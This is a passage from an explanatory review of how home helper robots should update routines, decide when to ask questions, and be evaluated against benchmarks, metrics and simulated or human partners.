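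Deleting is riskier with routines, because a routine can come back. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) simulates homes in which one resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. A robot that rewrites its summary of the home every night may replace the healthy routine with the sick one, then lose the sick one after the recovery. Keeping past sightings available helped the robot find things. An apple's old location is wrong once the apple moves, but a record that the resident eats on the sofa may be right whenever the resident is ill. The helper should record whose habit it is and the circumstances in which it applies.

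The helper can't tell from one correction whether a change is temporary or lasting. If the partner carries the plates from the kitchen table to the coffee table, the partner may have a guest or may have started eating there every night. If the two are equally likely, the helper's belief in the kitchen table for the next evening drops to 0.5, and a question is worthwhile again. Asking "Which table?" would settle only that evening, while "Just for tonight, or from now on?" takes about as long to answer and also helps the helper decide what to do on later evenings.

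## Testing whether the helper helped

Whatever rule a helper uses to act, wait or ask, its designer has to check that the partner is better off with the helper than without it. The usual way is to repeat a task in the same home, with everything starting where it did before, and change only the helper.

Suppose a designer does this with the three plates, and the partner working alone always needs 100 steps. On half the evenings there is already a fork on the correct table, so a helper that looks around can be certain. On the other half, it gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.7, as before. The savings are also unchanged, and each question takes the equivalent of 4 steps.

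| Condition, in order | Average steps | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner alone | 100 | | |
| Helper with a random goal | 105 | Partner alone | Harm from moving things with no idea of the goal |
| Helper that knows the goal | 80 | Partner alone | The most this helper's planning and movement can save |
| Helper under test, asking disabled | 86 | Random goal | The benefit of watching the partner and choosing help carefully |
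| Helper under test, forced to ask | 84 | Asking disabled | The value of the answers, minus the trouble of giving them |
| Helper under test, free to ask | 82 | Asking disabled and forced | How well the helper chooses its moments to ask |

If the partner is no faster with a helper that knows the goal than alone, the fault is in the helper's planning or movement, and better guesses about the goal won't fix it. Chang and colleagues' robot had this problem, since it knew the task and still slowed people down. In the example, the helper that knows the goal saves 20 steps and the helper that is free to ask saves 18, so not knowing the goal loses only 2. If the helper that is free to ask did worse than the one forced to ask, it would be failing to ask when it should.

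The random-goal helper should be as skilled as the others. In the tests for *Smart Help*, where the simulated partner can't do some steps alone, pairs finished 4.3% of tasks when the helper pursued a random goal and 59.3% when it knew the true one. But a helper that doesn't know the goal can still be useful if the partner is stuck. The benchmark *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC; Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which obstacles block a partner in a wheelchair. The partner alone delivered 7% of the objects, and a helper that chose its plans at random raised this to 21%. In such a task, a better result than the partner gets alone is therefore weak evidence that the helper guessed the goal well.

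In tests with people, the designer should vary the order of the conditions. If participants always work alone first, they will already know where the plates are when the helper arrives, and the helper will get credit for any improvement that comes from knowing this.

### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a helper has a speedup of 30% in eight episodes and −40% in the other two. The average is

(8 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.40) ÷ 10 = 0.16

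or 16%, which looks like a good result. If each episode takes 100 steps alone, the eight good ones take about 77 and the two bad ones about 167. The partner saves 185 steps and loses 133, so the ten episodes together are only about 5% shorter. The designer should also report that 20% of episodes were slower, and how bad the worst one was.

People's speed varies from one attempt to the next, so even a helper that did nothing would seem to slow about half of them. A second round of solo attempts shows how much their times change by chance.

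Rare harm takes many episodes to find. If a helper slows one episode in twenty, a test of ten episodes has a 60% chance of including no slow ones. A designer needs 59 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The human trial of MindZero had only four tasks, but it revealed the untrained model's slowdowns because they affected two of them.

### What to count besides time

Speedup is also a poor measure of how the partner spent the time. The table lists what else to report and whether the two 2024 benchmarks measure it.

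| What to report | How to count it | *Smart Help* | CHAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes slowed | Episodes that took longer than the partner needed alone | No | No |
| Work undone | Times the helper reversed a finished piece of the goal | No | No |
| Unneeded changes | Objects the helper moved that the goal didn't require | No | Partly, through the share of its deliveries that were wanted |
| Blocked moves | Steps the partner spent waiting for the helper or walking round it | No | No, but the researchers describe cases |
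| Questions asked | Number, kind and time taken to answer | Helper can't ask | Helper can't ask |
| Partner's own effort | Distance walked and objects carried, separate from time spent waiting | Partly, through whether the partner needed the help | No |

Evaluations should report the partner's effort separately from completion time, because a partner who waits 20 steps for plates finishes at the same time as one who walks 20 steps to fetch them. They should also report the number of questions separately. PACT's utility measure divides accuracy by the number of questions, which can give a helper that saves the partner no time or effort the same score as a good one.

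#### Smart Help and needed help

*Smart Help* introduces two measures. Helping necessity is the share of the helper's completed goals that the partner couldn't have completed alone. It counts as zero if the task fails. Suppose the partner can't open the microwave but can switch it off. A helper that does both scores 0.5, while one that only opens the door scores 1. The second measure, helping rate, is how often the helper helps when the partner needs it.

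During training, the helper earned 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but lost 30 points if the partner could have completed it alone. Adding this penalty late in training raised necessity from 0.455 to 0.498 and barely changed the success rate, which went from 48.8% to 48.3%. When the penalty applied from the start, the success rate was only 18.1%, perhaps because the helper learned to avoid helping before it learned how to help.

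The necessity figures need some caution. The reported necessity of 0.498 is higher than the success rate of 0.483, which is impossible under the printed formula, so the researchers must have calculated at least one of them differently.

A larger limitation is that the tests left out seven combinations of task and ability in which the partner could finish alone, so they can't show whether a helper gets in the way of a capable partner. They also represent the partner's feelings only by the fixed 30-point penalty, so handing plates to someone who could carry them always counts as unwelcome, though many people would be glad of the help.

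#### CHAIC and wanted deliveries

In CHAIC, the partner picks out about ten objects from a larger set and takes them to one place. The main score is the share of these objects delivered before time runs out. "Goal inference accuracy" is the share of the helper's deliveries that the partner wanted, so it measures the helper's actions rather than its beliefs about the goal.

These results are for a partner with no physical limits:

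| Helper | Wanted objects delivered by the pair | Helper's deliveries that were wanted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | |
| Random plans | 52% | 24% |
| GPT-4 with a model that recognizes the partner's actions | 65% | 25% |
| Knows the goal | 77% | 88% |

The GPT-4 helper raised the main score by 12 percentage points, although three quarters of the objects it delivered were unwanted. CHAIC doesn't subtract points for them, but in a home somebody would have to put them back.

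Another helper, run by GPT-4o, lowered the share of things delivered from 28% to 26% in a task where a child has to put them in a high place. Du and colleagues explain that this helper tended to follow its partner around without carrying anything, and sometimes blocked the way. The scores are from mid-2024 and out of date, but they show why blocked moves should be counted separately, since a two-point fall could come from slightly worse guesses or from a robot standing in a doorway.

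### Comparing speedups between papers

NOPA (Puig and colleagues) and MindZero (Zhang and colleagues) use the same speedup formula, but MindZero's baseline is the time the task takes when the helper stands still. This matters if the motionless helper is in the way, because the partner then walks round it in the baseline too, and the speedup doesn't count the resulting delay.

Other papers use different scales. Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, a simulator for people and robots sharing a home, report "relative efficiency", which is the ratio of steps alone to steps together, without subtracting 1. (The printed formula divides by the larger of the pair's steps and the time limit, which would always be the time limit. The published results fit the simple ratio.)

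| Steps alone | Steps together | Speedup | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 200% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.25 | 125% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 125 | −0.20 | 80% |

The best robot in the Habitat trial with people had a relative efficiency of 134%, or a speedup of 0.34. In NOPA's tests, the helper that knew the goal had a speedup of 1.29, or a relative efficiency of 229%. Misreading the 1.29 speedup as a relative efficiency of 129% would make the two helpers seem about equally effective. Even after conversion, the comparison means little, because the Habitat task involved two objects and a NOPA task could involve nine.

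CHAIC's "efficiency improvement" can't be converted. It is the change in the share of objects delivered, divided by the larger of the shares with and without the helper. Doubling the deliveries scores 0.5 and halving them scores −0.5, so the measure treats gains and losses more evenly than speedup does. But a pair that delivers everything gets no credit for finishing early.

The reported speedup also depends on how it is averaged. In the ten-episode example, the mean of the separate speedups was 16%, but dividing total steps without the helper by total steps with it gives a speedup of 5%. The Habitat figures match a ratio of average steps. MindZero's human trial averaged the per-task speedups, which favours a helper with a few large gains.

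Time limits also affect the score. If the limit is 250 steps and a failed episode counts as 250, a partner who needs 100 steps alone can never have a speedup below −0.6, however long the task would have taken without the limit. The success rate therefore has to appear beside the speedup.

Finally, a simulator may pause while the helper thinks. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, measured how much this matters for assistants that watch a simulated person cook and give spoken-style advice in text. With a short fixed delay, the person finished 60.9% of tasks in time with Gemini 4 Argon and 40.7% with Muse Glimmer. When the simulation kept running during each model's real response time, the ranking reversed, with figures of 33.1% and 42.7%. These assistants can't move objects, but a robot that takes several seconds to choose a plate would have the same problem.

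For these reasons, the safest comparisons are between helpers tested in the same paper. To compare helpers across papers, a designer would need the number of steps in every episode, with and without the helper.

### What simulated partners get wrong

A simulated partner can repeat a task hundreds of times without learning the home or getting tired, which makes it practical to test the six conditions. But the results depend on how closely the simulated partner resembles a person.

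#### Partners that match the helper's assumptions

In NOPA's main tests, the helper predicted its partner's next moves using the same program that controlled the partner. A person is harder to predict. NOPA drops a goal as soon as the partner leaves the predicted path, so if the planner wouldn't expect one move in ten, a correct goal with one predicted path has only a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of lasting ten moves. The network can propose the goal again, and the ranking of helpers was the same in NOPA's small human trial, but the simulated tests alone couldn't have shown that the ranking would hold with people.

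Zhang and colleagues made their grid-world partner less predictable by having it take a random action 15% of the time. This is a reasonable precaution, but people usually detour for a reason. Somebody who stops to wipe the table first will keep wiping for several steps.

In the Habitat tests, researchers trained one robot with a single simulated partner and then tested it in new homes. With the same partner, the pair finished 98.5% of tasks and had a relative efficiency of 159%. With a set of ten partners, about two thirds of them unfamiliar, the figures fell to 51% and 106%. The 106% is again an average of mixed results, since the robot made some of these partners much faster and slowed others down.

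#### Partners that don't adapt

Thirty people then did the Habitat task for ten episodes alone and ten with each of two robots. The second robot had trained with three simulated partners that divided the work in different ways.

| Robot trained with | Relative efficiency, simulated partners | Relative efficiency, people | Tasks finished, simulated partners | Tasks finished, people | Robot's share of the work, people |
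|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner | 106% | 134% | 51% | 100% | 36% |
| Three partners | About 102% | 123% | 72% | 100% | 44% |

Here the simulated partners made the robots look worse than they were, because people worked out what the robot was trying to do, changed their plans and moved aside to let it pass. The robots also had the correct destinations for both objects, so the trial tested how well they shared the work but didn't test whether they could guess those destinations.

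The researchers conclude that simulated partners can show which robot will do better with people, because the two robots ranked the same in relative efficiency with simulated partners as with people. This evidence is thin, since two robots would rank the same way half the time by chance, and the difference between them in the human trial wasn't statistically significant. The robot that did more of the work saved people less time on average, so a robot's share of the work is a poor substitute for measuring the time it saves.

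A partner that follows a fixed plan can't show frustration either. It won't take over a job because the helper keeps getting it wrong, and it won't stop listening, as people in GOMA's trial did when a helper made too many irrelevant remarks. A test with such a partner can reveal mistakes such as misplaced plates, but not how much they would bother a person.

#### Partners played by language models

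Language models can play users who object, change their minds and answer questions, but recent checks suggest that they introduce other problems. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people over 165 tasks, in which many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving and made the tasks easier. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users also ask more questions than people do. They made agents look more successful than they were on moderately difficult tasks and less successful than they were on the hardest ones. This work is about conversations with software agents, so the errors may be larger or smaller in a kitchen.

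The newest check is closer to household help. Zheng and colleagues had 45 people do cooking tasks in their simulator, each with three anonymous assistants, and compared them with simulated cooks. The two groups' remarks were similar in length (0.89 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), but the simulated cooks spoke far more often (0.05 on the same scale), perhaps because the program kept prompting them to choose whether to speak. Such a partner makes questions seem less burdensome than they are, and may volunteer information that a person wouldn't think to mention.

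The choice of language model to play the novice also affects the results. In two separate experiments, the same small assistant helped a simulated novice finish 33.3% of tasks when Gemini 3.7 Flash played the novice and 64.4% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Training the assistant added only 8.9 percentage points in the first experiment and 3.3 in the second. A designer who changed the simulated partner between tests of two versions of a helper could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the helper.

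The automatic ratings of the assistants' replies were more reliable. Two language models checked each reply for accuracy, relevance, usefulness, attention to what the user wanted, and brevity. When people preferred one assistant to another, the ratings matched their preference 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings are useful because cooks can succeed despite bad advice. With a fixed delay, cooks finished about 40% of tasks with either Muse Glimmer or GPT-6 Astra, but the quality ratings were 21.6% and 76.0%, respectively.

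A sensible compromise is to use several simulated partners, including one that plans differently from what the helper's model predicts and one that puts misplaced objects back. If the ranking of two helpers depends on the partner, only a trial with people can show which helper is better. Estimates of how much a question burdens someone should come from people in any case.

### People who need help and don't ask for it

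Even with real people, a designer can't treat silence as a sign that all is well. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to build a 32-piece puzzle in a laboratory. A robot arm fetched pieces on command. The researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box so that everybody would get stuck. Participants could say "need help" to reach a human assistant outside the room, who couldn't see them.

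On average, participants showed signs of needing help for 28% of the task, and waited 2.1 minutes to ask for it after realizing they needed it. Two never asked. Two failed to finish, and another two finished without the missing piece. A test that counted only requests for help would have missed most of these problems.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said they feared bothering the human assistant, and 7 feared being judged. Even so, 14 preferred asking a human for help over getting it unasked. They showed no such preference with a robot. Eleven liked the idea of asking it for help and 11 liked the idea of getting help unasked, so some must have liked both. Six said that help offered too soon can be annoying and make the work less efficient, and that an expert might want the robot to wait longer.

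The robot never gave anyone this kind of help, so participants' answers about it are predictions. The remarks about experts are also based on what participants expected experts to want. San Martin and colleagues call for a study comparing requested help from a human, requested help from a robot and unrequested help from a robot.

The delay in asking is the finding most likely to carry over to a home, because the researchers observed it directly and people outside factories also fear being a nuisance. A kitchen trial could measure it the same way, by timing the gap between the first sign of trouble and the request. But the gap may be much longer or shorter when the partner is in their own kitchen and knows the helper well. The kind of help people want probably depends on the chore too. Seven participants preferred hints to complete help, which makes sense for a puzzle, but hints are little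 use to someone who just wants three plates put on the table.
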